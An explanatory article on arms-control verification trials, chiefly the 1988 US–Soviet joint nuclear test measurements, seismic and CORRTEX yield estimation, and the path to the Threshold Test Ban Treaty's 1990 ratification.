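# Why some verification trials led to ratified treaties and others stalled

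## What a verification trial is and what stands between it and a binding treaty

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and governments that sign them usually want a way to check that the others comply, such as satellites, seismometers or factory inspectors. A verification trial is a test of such methods that states hold before the treaty that would use them takes effect. States have run trials of methods for monitoring nuclear explosions, chemical plants and weapons, but only some of the treaties they had in mind were ratified.

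Verification trials for two treaties on nuclear testing were followed by different outcomes. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists together measured two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. About two years later, the US Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground tests above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT), by 98 votes to 0. The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* gives that tally, and Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562* records the same tally on 25 September 1990 for a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. From 1976 to 1996, scientists from more than 50 countries designed and tested a seismic network that could monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which contains that ban, opened for signature in September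 1996 but is still not in force, as the Peace and Health Blog noted in *30 years later* (2026).

### Who runs the trial

The United States and the Soviet Union ran the 1988 explosions as a joint trial. A December 1987 deal allowed each side to measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The Nevada explosion cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors, the official in charge of the site told the newspaper in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. In a joint trial, each side watches the method work with its own people and instruments present, so neither has to take the other's word, but each has to let the rival's experts into a secret site.

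Many states can also run a trial together, as they did with the seismic network. Console's *The GSE Story* dates the network's first technical test to 1984. Such a trial shows whether dozens of stations and data centres can work as one system, which two rival states could not find out on their own.

The cheapest arrangement is a trial inspection, in which a state rehearses a proposed inspection at a real site, usually on its own territory. Governments did this at chemical plants while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host learns what an inspection would cost and which secrets it would expose. Other governments learn much less, because they get a report on a site the host picked and have to decide how far to believe it.

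A trial can come after the treaty text is written. In 1988 the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was already fourteen years old but still lacked a verification protocol (an attached agreement with the rules for measuring and inspecting) that both sides accepted. On the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House said the two countries had designed the experiment to make it easier to agree on verification measures (Reagan Library, 1988).

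### From a text to a treaty that binds

Even a successful verification trial doesn't bind any state. Negotiators must first write its methods into a treaty text. Several bodies must then approve that text, and any one of them can block it.

Negotiators first have to agree on the treaty's text. Even two rivals can fail to do this, and in a large forum one objector may be enough to prevent agreement. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiates multilateral arms treaties, works by consensus, and its talks on the comprehensive test ban ended on 9 August 1996 without reaching one. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote a month later, which the Peace and Health Blog calls an unusual ending. The negotiators of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention never agreed on a text.

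Governments then sign the treaty, which closes the negotiation but, for most arms treaties, does not yet bind the state. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) includes among its examples SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces. The United States never ratified it, because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though both sides promised to keep to its terms for as long as the other did. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993 to cut their warheads further, never entered into force and was defunct by 2002.

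Most states put a signed treaty before their legislature before it becomes binding. The American version of this step matters most here because it decided the fate of both test-ban treaties in the United States. The Constitution lets the President make treaties only with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, which requires the approval of two thirds of the senators present. According to a study of treaty-making printed for the U.S. Senate in 2001, the President may hold a signed treaty back, and once he submits it, it goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, which can decline to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty, unlike a bill, does not lapse at the end of a Congress, so it can stay in committee for years without anyone voting against it. This is what usually happens to treaties without enough support. The Threshold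 Test Ban Treaty has a document number from the Congress of 1975–76, and the U.S. Senate's calendar shows that the committee reported it favourably on 14 September 1990.

A simple majority on the Senate floor can amend the treaty's text or attach reservations, which change what the United States promises. The other party has to accept such changes, so a majority can keep a treaty from taking effect even when the Senate formally approves it. Tax treaties with Thailand and Brazil in the 1960s never took effect after the Senate attached reservations that one side or the other would not accept.

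Only the final vote requires the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can block a treaty if all 100 senators vote. The Treaty of Versailles failed in 1920 with 49 votes in favour and 35 against, seven votes short. *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*, from Voteview, records that the comprehensive test ban got 48 votes in favour and 51 against in October 1999, when it needed 66. The Senate technically kept the test ban treaty available for another vote.

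Ratification is the formal act by which a state binds itself to a treaty it has signed. In the United States, the President ratifies treaties, although newspapers often write that the Senate does. The Senate must approve a treaty first, and the President can still decide not to ratify it. President George H. W. Bush signed the instruments of ratification for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion treaty on 8 December 1990, according to his statement in the George H.W. Bush Library (1990).

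A treaty starts to bind its parties when it enters into force, which may happen soon after ratification or never. A treaty between two states usually enters into force when they exchange their instruments of ratification. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did so on 11 December 1990, three days after Bush signed, according to the Arms Control Association. Multilateral treaties set their own conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, the comprehensive test ban requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can keep it out of force by not ratifying. The treaty has 178 ratifications in total, according to the association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, but these cannot make up for a missing one on that list. States can also revoke their ratification, as Russia did on 8 November 2023 after ratifying in 2000, according to *Frequently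 asked questions* from the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network.

### How much verification is enough

Senators judge whether a treaty is verifiable by the American standard of "effective verification", which does not require the United States to catch every violation. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, defines it as confidence that the United States can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. In the 1970s the official word was "adequate". According to *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the Reagan administration replaced it with "effective" and meant something stricter, with more weight on inspections inside the other country.

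Someone has to decide how much cheating would be significant. Before the Senate voted on the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty in 1990, its Select Committee on Intelligence asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, how much Soviet cheating would matter militarily. In its report, *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), the committee granted that the Soviets could test slightly above the 150-kiloton limit without the United States being certain of it. Testing far above the limit would have required a long, costly and risky deception, and the committee judged this level of monitoring sufficient.

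Woolf also distinguishes monitoring, which means collecting data, from the later judgment about whether the other side has complied. She calls that judgment essentially political, since the data nearly always leave some doubt and leaders have to decide how much to accept. A trial can improve the data and show how much doubt remains, but it can't determine how much is acceptable to a senator. Leaders sometimes approve a treaty knowing that it can't be effectively verified, and The Foreign Service Journal (2009) cites the Senate's approval of the Biological Weapons Convention as an example.

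### Random error, bias and calibration

Much of what we can learn from a trial concerns two kinds of error, and a post office scale can show the difference. Suppose the office refuses parcels over 20 kilograms, and a customer brings one that weighs 19. An unsteady scale might show 18.6, then 19.5, then 18.9. This is random error, and it averages out, so the mean of the three readings is 19.0.

Now suppose the scale is steady but reads 10 percent high. The same parcel shows 20.9 every time, and a thousand weighings would still average 20.9. This is bias, an error that pushes every measurement the same way. It is the more damaging of the two in a treaty, because it makes an honest party appear to cheat repeatedly, and more readings only make the accuser more confident.

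The remedy is calibration, which means correcting a measuring method against cases whose true value is known or agreed. The clerk puts a certified 10-kilogram weight on the scale, sees 11, and then divides every reading by 1.1. The parcel's corrected weight is 19.0 kilograms, which clears the customer. But this works only if the clerk and the customer both accept that the reference weighs 10 kilograms, and if the scale errs in the same proportion at 20 kilograms as at 10, and rivals can dispute either point.

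Specialists often state uncertainty as a "factor", since many errors grow with the thing measured. If a cruder scale is accurate to within a factor of 1.5 at 95 percent confidence and shows 20 kilograms, the true weight should lie between 13.3 kilograms (20 divided by 1.5) and 30 kilograms (20 multiplied by 1.5). Ranges calculated this way contain the true weight about 19 times in 20. This range is so wide that the reading is almost no help in judging whether the parcel is over the limit. A factor of 1.1 narrows the range to between 18.2 and 22 kilograms. A scale that accurate would catch a parcel of 30 kilograms but would still be no use for one of 20.5.

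A better method can change an estimate, narrow the uncertainty around it, or both. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported both effects for Soviet nuclear tests. American experts had learned more about the geology of the Soviet sites, improved their analysis and calibrated their seismic methods with on-site measurements. Their uncertainty shrank, and they lowered their estimates of the size of past Soviet explosions.

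### Four explanations

There are four candidate explanations for why some trials led to ratified treaties and others did not. Each names one factor that should be present in the successes and absent in the failures. A case can therefore count against an explanation if the factor was present but no binding treaty followed, or if a treaty followed without it. For this test to be fair, the evidence that the factor was present must predate the outcome.

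An engineer would probably look first to technical maturity to explain why some trials led to ratified treaties and others stalled. On this view, states ratify when the verification methods work well enough and hold back when they don't. Current thinking about agreements on artificial intelligence includes a similar idea. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways for governments to check on each other's AI programmes. They judge that most of these need years of research first, and suggest that effective mechanisms could be a catalyst for agreements. A verification network that performed well in its trials but still got no treaty in force would count against this explanation, as would a treaty that states ratified while its methods were half-finished.

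Scher and Thiergart put at least as much weight on political will, by which they mean committed support from the people who decide. Given enough of it, they argue, governments could often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors into data centres. But political will can be used to explain any treaty after the fact, by saying that the leaders must have wanted it because it was ratified. To be testable, it has to be visible beforehand, in public commitments or in something leaders gave up, such as the secrecy of a test site. The explanation then fails if leaders on all sides made such concessions and still got no treaty, or if a treaty was ratified under leaders who had shown little interest. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification suggests that arguments about verification often hide arguments about whether arms control is desirable at all. If so, some trials addressed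 objections about verification that nobody really held.

The domestic ratification politics explanation concerns people who can block a treaty after the leaders have agreed on it. The same book, published by the Stockholm institute SIPRI, attributed the failure of recent US–Soviet treaties to enter into force "entirely" to the Senate, but also blamed Presidents Carter and Reagan for not having pressed the Senate to act since 1979. This combines two explanations. It seems clearer to count a president's own reluctance as a lack of will, and to apply the domestic politics explanation only when a legislature refuses a treaty or credibly threatens to. Evidence against that explanation would then include a treaty that collapsed before any legislature had a say in it, or one that a legislature approved despite having enough known opponents to stop it.

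The remaining possible explanation is that some trials could settle a disputed measurement. A trial would help if a question of fact was holding up the treaty, the trial could answer it, and both sides accepted the answer. An account of the 1988 explosions in *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, states outright that comparing the two sides' methods would allow agreement on the protocol and so bring about ratification, and that it did. Two kinds of case would count against this explanation: a trial that settled the disputed measurement while the treaty stayed unratified, and a treaty that followed trials with no disputed measurement to settle. The testimony of Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, also counts against it. The Center quotes him as certain that the main result was the chance to get to know the American nuclear physicists,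 and that the monitoring procedures came second.

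## The dispute over Soviet test yields and the joint experiment of 1988

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974, a month before Nixon resigned. They had hoped for an agreement on strategic weapons, but it was not ready. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that both men wanted a quick deal on testing to show that the summit had succeeded. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit came from bargaining inside the American government. The director of its arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. Before the Soviets replied, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the Secretary of Defense would not go below 150, so Kissinger raised the offer. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, so verification probably had little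 to do with the choice.

Both countries could test larger weapons until the limit took effect at the end of March 1976. The director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American warheads, testified in 1987 that the United States had used the interval to certify the warheads of two new missiles, and that it normally assumed the Soviets had done much the same. Small breaches after 1976 would therefore have gained the Soviet Union less than one might think. Because designers can't predict a yield exactly, the treaty also tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, under what people in the field called the "whoops" clause.

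Both governments planned to check compliance with the limit using seismometers. To calibrate the readings, the original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area. But this exchange was due only on ratification, and the United States didn't ratify, partly because senators were uncertain about Soviet yields. The data could have reduced that uncertainty, but the two sides didn't exchange test data until June 1988. An earlier exchange might not have satisfied the doubters, since neither side could have checked the yields that the other declared. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that many experts questioned the value of such data for this reason.

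### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends compression waves, called P waves, through the body of the Earth, and stations thousands of kilometres away record them. A seismologist measures the amplitude of the ground motion, divides it by the period of the wave, takes the logarithm and adds a correction for distance. The result is the body-wave magnitude, written mb. An increase of one unit in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion.

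To turn a magnitude into a yield, the seismologist needs a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, published one for part of the Shagan River area, the section of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union held its largest tests after 1976:

mb = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. For an explosion at the 150-kiloton limit, log Y is 2.18, so mb should be about 6.20.

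If P waves from this site arrive 0.1 units stronger than the analyst realises, the stations record 6.30. The analyst subtracts 4.48 to get 1.82, divides by 0.79 to get 2.30, and raises 10 to that power to get about 200 kilotons, so a lawful test looks like a serious violation. An unrecognised offset of 0.1 units multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.1/0.79), or about 1.34, at any yield. Averaging over more stations or more tests does not remove this error.

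The real offset was several times larger than that. American analysts had based their formula on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and stiff and transmits the wave well. The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference between the two sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. An analyst who used the slope of Sykes's formula but ignored this difference would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2, so a test at the limit would appear to be 360 to 480 kilotons.

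American experts had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, as van der Vink and Paine recount. The government therefore subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, and the experts disagreed about how large the correction should be.

Most of the evidence on that was indirect. Geophysicists inferred the hot rock under Nevada from the heat flowing out of the ground, from electrical conductivity, and from the loss of high frequencies in waves that passed through it. They also compared P waves with surface waves, which travel along the crust and largely bypass the hot zone. When explosions produced equally strong surface waves, the P waves from North America were weaker than those from Eurasia. Panels of seismologists working for the government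 repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times in about a decade. Each increase lowered the estimated yields of past Soviet tests. But nobody from outside the Soviet Union had measured the yield of an explosion on site at Semipalatinsk, and an error of a tenth of a magnitude unit in the correction was enough to change whether the Soviet Union seemed to be cheating.

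### The accusation and the seismologists' answer

The Reagan administration told Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Moscow maintained that it was keeping to the limit. The United States noted that several explosions at Shagan River had clearly higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. It also noted that the largest Soviet tests there had grown markedly about two years after the limit took effect, which suggested that the Soviets had first obeyed it and then stopped.

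Seismologists outside the government had been disputing this for some time. In a 1984 paper, Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University calculated that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size, at close to 150 kilotons. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, people who believed the Soviets were cheating had claimed yields from 260 to 800 kilotons. An uncorrected Nevada formula could explain the lower part of that range, but not 800. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes (1987) argued that the treaty had restrained Soviet warhead development.

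The near-identical sizes seem to me-too precise to be an accident of geology.

A country that obeys a yield limit will test many of its larger weapons close to that limit, while one that ignores it has no reason to keep stopping at the same yield.

The Office of Technology Assessment published yield estimates by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. With a correction of 0.35 units, P waves alone gave yields between 140 and 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Including surface-wave data, where available, lowered the average to 150. If the right correction had been 0.25, the P-wave average would have been over 200, so the reassuring result depended on the correction as much as the alarming one did.

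Other evidence for compliance depended less on the correction. If both countries test at the limit, about half of all unbiased yield estimates will fall above it. With a correction somewhat below 0.35, roughly 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests under the same method. Livermore's own statistical studies found that the Soviets were observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons. This finding carries some weight because a weapons laboratory had no obvious interest in defending the Soviet record.

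The growth in yields after two years had an innocent explanation too. The Soviets may have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site. Their tests in Kazakhstan had also shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. The agency argued further that a government that had cheated at the Soviet site would hardly have offered to have it calibrated, because the calibration would apply to old seismograms as well as new ones.

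A private project had already begun work on calibration. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up a few seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. American scientists installed the instruments, and the Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded a 0.01-kiloton explosion. But a nuclear test at the 150-kiloton limit is 15,000 times larger, and the right correction may differ between very small and very large explosions, so the project could not settle the dispute. It nevertheless put American instruments beside a secret test site before the two governments had agreed to measure each other's explosions.

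### How CORRTEX works

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for hydrodynamic methods, which measure the speed of the shock wave in the rock a few metres from the explosion and use it to estimate yield. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) explains the American technique, CORRTEX, in detail.

The testing country places its device at the bottom of a shaft, called the emplacement hole, which is about 650 metres deep for a yield near 150 kilotons. The monitoring team drills a satellite hole beside it, slightly deeper and no more than about 10 metres from the centre of the explosion, and lowers an electrical cable into it. The electromagnetic pulse from the explosion reaches the recorder on the surface first and marks the starting time. The shock wave then spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up.

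Meanwhile the recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, reflects off the crushed point and returns. The round-trip time gives the length of cable still intact, which locates the crushed point to within about 5 centimetres. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the distance from the explosion to the shock front. If the cable hangs 10 metres to one side of the device and the shock has crushed it up to 11 metres above the device's level, the front is √(10² + 11²), or about 15 metres, from the centre.

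Analysts convert this distance into a yield with the Los Alamos formula:

R = a W^(1/3) (t / W^(1/3))^b

R is the radius of the shock front in metres, t the time since the explosion in milliseconds and W the yield in kilotons. In the version Lamb used, a is 6.29 and b is 0.475. Collecting the powers of W gives a simpler form:

R = 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475

The small exponent on W makes it difficult to determine yield from the position of the shock front. After one millisecond, the front from a 150-kiloton explosion is 15.1 metres out. The front from a 200-kiloton explosion, which releases a third more energy, is only 80 centimetres farther out, at 15.9 metres.

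When the formula is solved for yield, W grows as R to the power of 1/0.175, or about 5.7, so small errors in distance become large errors in yield. An error of 1 metre at 15 metres is 6.7 percent of the distance but about 38 percent of the yield, or 57 kilotons at the limit. Lamb gives a round figure of 50 kilotons, which the formula reproduces at 17 metres, near the middle of the zone that analysts use. The 5-centimetre error of the electronics amounts to only about 3 kilotons. The greater danger is a poor survey of two holes hundreds of metres deep, or a cable that wanders inside its hole and makes the shock wave seem faster than it is.

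The formula is also an empirical fit to past tests and isn't derived from a general theory. It works where the radius of the shock front depends very little on the type of rock, which American scientists had established mainly for the rocks of the Nevada site. When Lamb applied it to an older cable measurement of a 62-kiloton explosion in granite, it gave very nearly the true yield. For a small explosion in loose sediment, it gave about 60 percent of the true yield. Different groups had used different values of a and b, and one group's revisions had changed its own estimates by tens of percent.

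These weaknesses undercut claims by CORRTEX supporters in congressional hearings that hydrodynamic methods eliminated bias and were "direct" while seismic ones were not. Lamb rejected both claims. Both methods infer the yield from a signal that has travelled through rock, and a wrong assumption about the rock will bias either estimate.

CORRTEX was also much more intrusive. Foreign personnel would have to spend about ten weeks at the test site for each explosion, and the host would have to accept limits on the size of its equipment underground. The method wasn't reliable below several tens of kilotons, because the cable would have to hang within a few metres of the device. It couldn't be used to verify a complete test ban, because the monitoring team has to know in advance where the explosion will be.

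### Comparing the accuracies

The administration argued for CORRTEX on the grounds that remote seismic methods were not accurate enough for effective verification. The State Department put the uncertainty of those methods at about a factor of two. The uncertainties claimed for the different methods, all at 95 percent confidence and for large explosions at the Soviet site, were as follows.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Likely range for a reading of 150 kilotons |
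|---|---|---|
| Official US seismic method | 2 | 75–300 |
| Best seismic methods, site not calibrated | 1.5–1.6 | 100–225 at best, 94–240 at worst |
| Best seismic methods, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX, as the State Department expected | 1.3 | 115–195 |

The first improvement in the table comes from using several kinds of seismic wave together. If three methods each have an uncertainty factor of 2 and their random errors are independent, the combined factor is about 1.5. Combining methods does not reduce an error that all three share, so the next improvement needs calibration. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that calibrated seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. It suggested using CORRTEX on a few calibration explosions, after which the foreign teams could leave, but the administration wanted CORRTEX used at every test above 50 kilotons.

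Neither factor of 1.3 had been established for Semipalatinsk. The seismic figure assumed a calibration that nobody had yet carried out. The United States had never used CORRTEX at a Soviet site. It had lowered the cable into the emplacement hole at about 100 of its own tests but had used a satellite hole only a few times. Lamb found no systematic review of the method's accuracy.

He also doubted that the United States needed such precision. Even with an uncertainty of a factor of two, a 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the limit, and two such tests would have one chance in 1,600 of both appearing to comply. A country planning a series of large violations could not count on random error to hide them. With a factor of 1.3, a 164-kiloton test would still have one chance in four of passing. CORRTEX would reduce the uncertainty but would not catch small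 breaches reliably, and the administration had not explained the military danger of the violations that only CORRTEX would detect. Its stronger argument concerned bias. As long as the correction for Semipalatinsk depended on indirect evidence, it was reasonable to ask for on-site measurement.

### Designing the joint experiment

In April 1987 the Soviet Union suggested experiments at both test sites. The two leaders agreed to them that December, and in January 1988 twenty testing experts from each country visited the other's site. The governments signed the formal agreement at the Moscow summit on 31 May. It ran to 105 single-spaced pages with its annex.

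Each country could measure both explosions with cables in the emplacement hole and a satellite hole, and with recordings from five designated seismic stations on each side. In June each also handed over seismic recordings, geological information and yields for five of its past tests, so that the seismologists would have more than one new explosion to work with. The Soviets said they could not drill the deep holes as precisely as the Americans required, so the United States flew its own drilling equipment and crew to Semipalatinsk in seven of its largest transport aircraft.

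A weakness of the experiment was that the visiting country had no independent yield figure against which to check the measuring methods. The Soviets had originally proposed that each country bring its own nuclear device to the other's site. The visitors would then have known the yield from the device's design, without relying on a cable or seismometer. Instead, each country exploded its own device at home, and the two sides agreed to accept the hydrodynamic reading from the emplacement hole as the yield for the experiment.

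The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a reference yield that was itself measured by one of the disputed methods. This was good enough to test the seismic methods against CORRTEX and to show whether a cable in a satellite hole gave the same yield as one in the emplacement hole. It could not reveal an error that affected both cable measurements, such as a formula that did not suit the rock.

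### The readings from Nevada and Semipalatinsk

The American test, Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988. Lamb, relying on press reports, writes that experts expected a yield of about 140 kilotons and that the US seismic network confirmed it. However, the administration preferred the hydrodynamic method, and the two American readings using it were slightly above 150 and slightly above 160 kilotons. By those readings, the demonstration test seemed to have exceeded the 150-kiloton limit.

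The discrepancy was 7 to 14 percent, well within the factor of 1.3 that the State Department expected at Semipalatinsk, but the department had claimed an accuracy of 15 percent for Nevada. Lamb calculated that if the true yield was 140 kilotons, a single reading had only about a one in 40 chance of exceeding 160. The second reading was also high. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to make a radiochemical estimate, which uses the products of the nuclear reactions and is usually more accurate than either of the other methods. Kearsarge was an easy test for seismology because American analysts had calibrated their formula in Nevada. Even so, it showed that CORRTEX readings could not simply be treated as the true yield when judging other methods.

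The Soviet test on 14 September mattered more for the accusation of cheating because it was the first at Semipalatinsk whose yield foreign experts measured on site. According to a New York Times report that Sykes cites, the American hydrodynamic reading was 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated 113 kilotons from seismic waves. They used calibration curves that seismologists had derived before the experiment, so nobody had adjusted the curves to fit the result. The seismic estimate differed from the on-site readings by 2 and 7 percent, whereas a correction that was wrong by 0.1 units would have put it off by about a third.

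One explosion can't determine the correction exactly, since its seismic reading contains random error. The different kinds of wave also did not agree perfectly, and surface waves alone were consistent with a yield of up to 145 kilotons. The correction also varied within the test area. Sykes later found that, for the same yield, P waves from the north-east of Shagan River were about 0.145 magnitude units weaker than those from the south-west. By his formula, an analyst who ignored this difference could misjudge the relative size of two explosions by a factor of 1.5. The data on five past tests may have helped the governments with this problem, but the yields of those tests were still classified in 1991, as were the official results of both joint explosions.

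In 1989 Soviet scientists published yields for a number of tests from before the treaty, which gave outside researchers another check. The published yields for two 1972 tests were 165 and 140 kilotons, and Sykes's seismic estimates were 154 and 138. This comparison did not rely on CORRTEX, and it supported the same curves.

With the improved method, Sykes found every Shagan River test from the start of the limit to mid-1988 consistent with compliance. Five had best estimates above 150 kilotons, the highest being 170, and he acknowledged that his method could not rule out breaches of the limit by 10 percent or less. Estimates for individual tests had also changed considerably. Sykes and his colleagues had earlier put the 170-kiloton test, from October 1984, at 140. The evidence against tests of 260 kilotons or more is therefore strong, but it is much weaker against an occasional test of 165.

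The critics of the cheating charge were largely right about the size of the correction. The administration was right that an on-site measurement could reduce the uncertainty, and it showed that such a measurement was practical at a secret site. But the results gave little support to its claim that every large test needed one.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who wanted to go on testing used accuracy as a pretext. In their view, these officials presented the uncertainties of one American procedure as a fatal flaw of seismology because a verifiable threshold treaty might have led to a complete ban. Both men had taken part in the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. The administration did not explain why it needed a factor of 1.3, which fits their account. But some of the doubts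 may have been sincere, since before September 1988 a careful analyst could still have worried about an error of a tenth of a magnitude unit. The joint experiment could relieve that worry, but the two governments still had to negotiate when each would let the other's cables into its test site. They settled this in the protocol of 1990.

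## How the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came to be ratified in 1990

Gerald Ford took over the treaty when Nixon resigned, but he did not send it to the Senate for two years. The Soviet Union had insisted on keeping "peaceful" nuclear explosions out of the 1974 text, because some of its civilian projects might need more than 150 kilotons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained that American officials saw no essential difference between a peaceful device and a weapon, so they wanted one limit for both. A companion treaty of May 1976 applied the same limit to peaceful explosions, and Ford submitted both treaties that July, about three months before he lost the presidential election.

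The Senate held hearings on the 150-kiloton treaty in 1977 but did not vote. Ratification stalled under President Jimmy Carter at least partly because he wanted to ban nuclear tests altogether, and his government held talks with the Soviet Union and Britain on a complete ban. In the 1990 Senate debate, majority leader George Mitchell attributed the long delay to the talks on further limits and the search for better verification (Congressional Record, 1990). Carter's talks produced no treaty, and Ronald Reagan did not resume them.

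### Reagan's conditions

Reagan opposed ratification until 1986, arguing that the treaty needed better verification. In March of that year he offered Mikhail Gorbachev a commitment to ask the Senate to approve the treaty if Moscow accepted his verification terms.

In the autumn, the House of Representatives put more pressure on Reagan by trying to use the annual defence bill to stop tests above 1 kiloton for a year, just as he was preparing to meet Gorbachev at Reykjavik. To get that provision dropped, Reagan promised to put the treaties before the next Congress as a first order of business and, once both countries had ratified them, to "immediately" propose talks on further limits. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee in 1990, recalled that White House staff had wanted to remove the word "immediately" and that the congressional side had insisted on keeping it.

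In January 1987, Reagan asked the Senate to approve the treaties, but on terms that ruled out ratification soon. He would not ratify them until the Soviet Union had agreed to direct yield measurements at its test sites and the Senate had approved that agreement as well. The Foreign Relations Committee sent the treaties to the floor in February, but they advanced no further.

Two senators later gave different explanations for this. Claiborne Pell, the committee's Democratic chairman, blamed the administration for wanting the Senate to go through the whole process twice. Jesse Helms, its senior Republican, pointed to a letter in which 34 Republican senators told Reagan that they could not vote for the treaties without new protocols that used CORRTEX.

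Both accounts may be true. The threat was credible because 34 senators can block a treaty. But these 34 were asking Reagan for something he was already demanding from Moscow, so they were not really opposing him. It is impossible to tell from the events of 1987 whether either obstacle alone would have stopped the treaty.

### From the experiment to the protocols

In September 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed to open new talks on nuclear testing. The negotiators would first work on how to verify the two old treaties, and the joint experiment was meant to help. The talks began in November, and the two explosions followed in August and September 1988. Before Reagan left office the next January, the negotiators had agreed in principle on a protocol for the companion treaty. The protocol for the threshold treaty was harder, and they reached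 provisional agreement on it in September 1989.

George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed both protocols on 1 June 1990. In his message to the Senate (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), Bush asked senators to substitute them for the protocols that Ford had submitted. He acknowledged that the new rules would change how the United States ran its test site, and called the changes "manageable".

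Under the threshold treaty's new protocol, each country had to open its larger tests to the other:

| Planned yield | What the other country could do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the site, check how the host had placed the device, and take rock samples |
| Above 50 kilotons | Measure the shock wave with a cable, record the test at three seismic stations inside the testing country, or both |

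The inspection above 35 kilotons did not measure yield, but the rock samples would help seismologists interpret their readings from abroad.

The administration explained both numbers in written answers to Helms. The 50-kiloton level allowed for a seismic estimate that was wrong by a factor of three. A test below 50 kilotons should then never look larger than 150 kilotons from a distance, so the United States would have the right to measure on site any test that looked like a violation.

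The 35-kiloton level dealt with deliberate cheating. A country can muffle the seismic signal by exploding the device in a large cavity or in porous rock. For explosions above 150 kilotons, American officials thought it unlikely that anyone could shrink the signal by more than a factor of four or five. To keep inspectors away, a country would have to make its test look smaller than 35 kilotons. Muffling by a factor of four could hide a test of at most 140 kilotons, which was legal, and a factor of five could hide one of at most 175.

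A country could still have kept the measuring teams out by declaring all its tests to be below 50 kilotons. The protocol therefore guaranteed two cable measurements a year for the first five years and one a year after that, as long as the country carried out that many tests. The testing country chose which of its largest tests would be measured. American negotiators accepted this because the other side could only choose if it had a list of the planned yields of every test, and they did not want to hand over their own.

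Each side also worried about what the visitors' equipment might record. Visitors had to bring key items in two identical sets. The host chose which set they would use and could spend 30 days searching the other for forbidden electronics. After the test, it could also search the set that had been used.

The experiment had given the negotiators practice with such arrangements, though only at two explosions. Senator Richard Lugar told the Senate that it was still unclear whether every procedure would suit both countries. The protocol therefore let a joint commission change technical details without another round of ratification.

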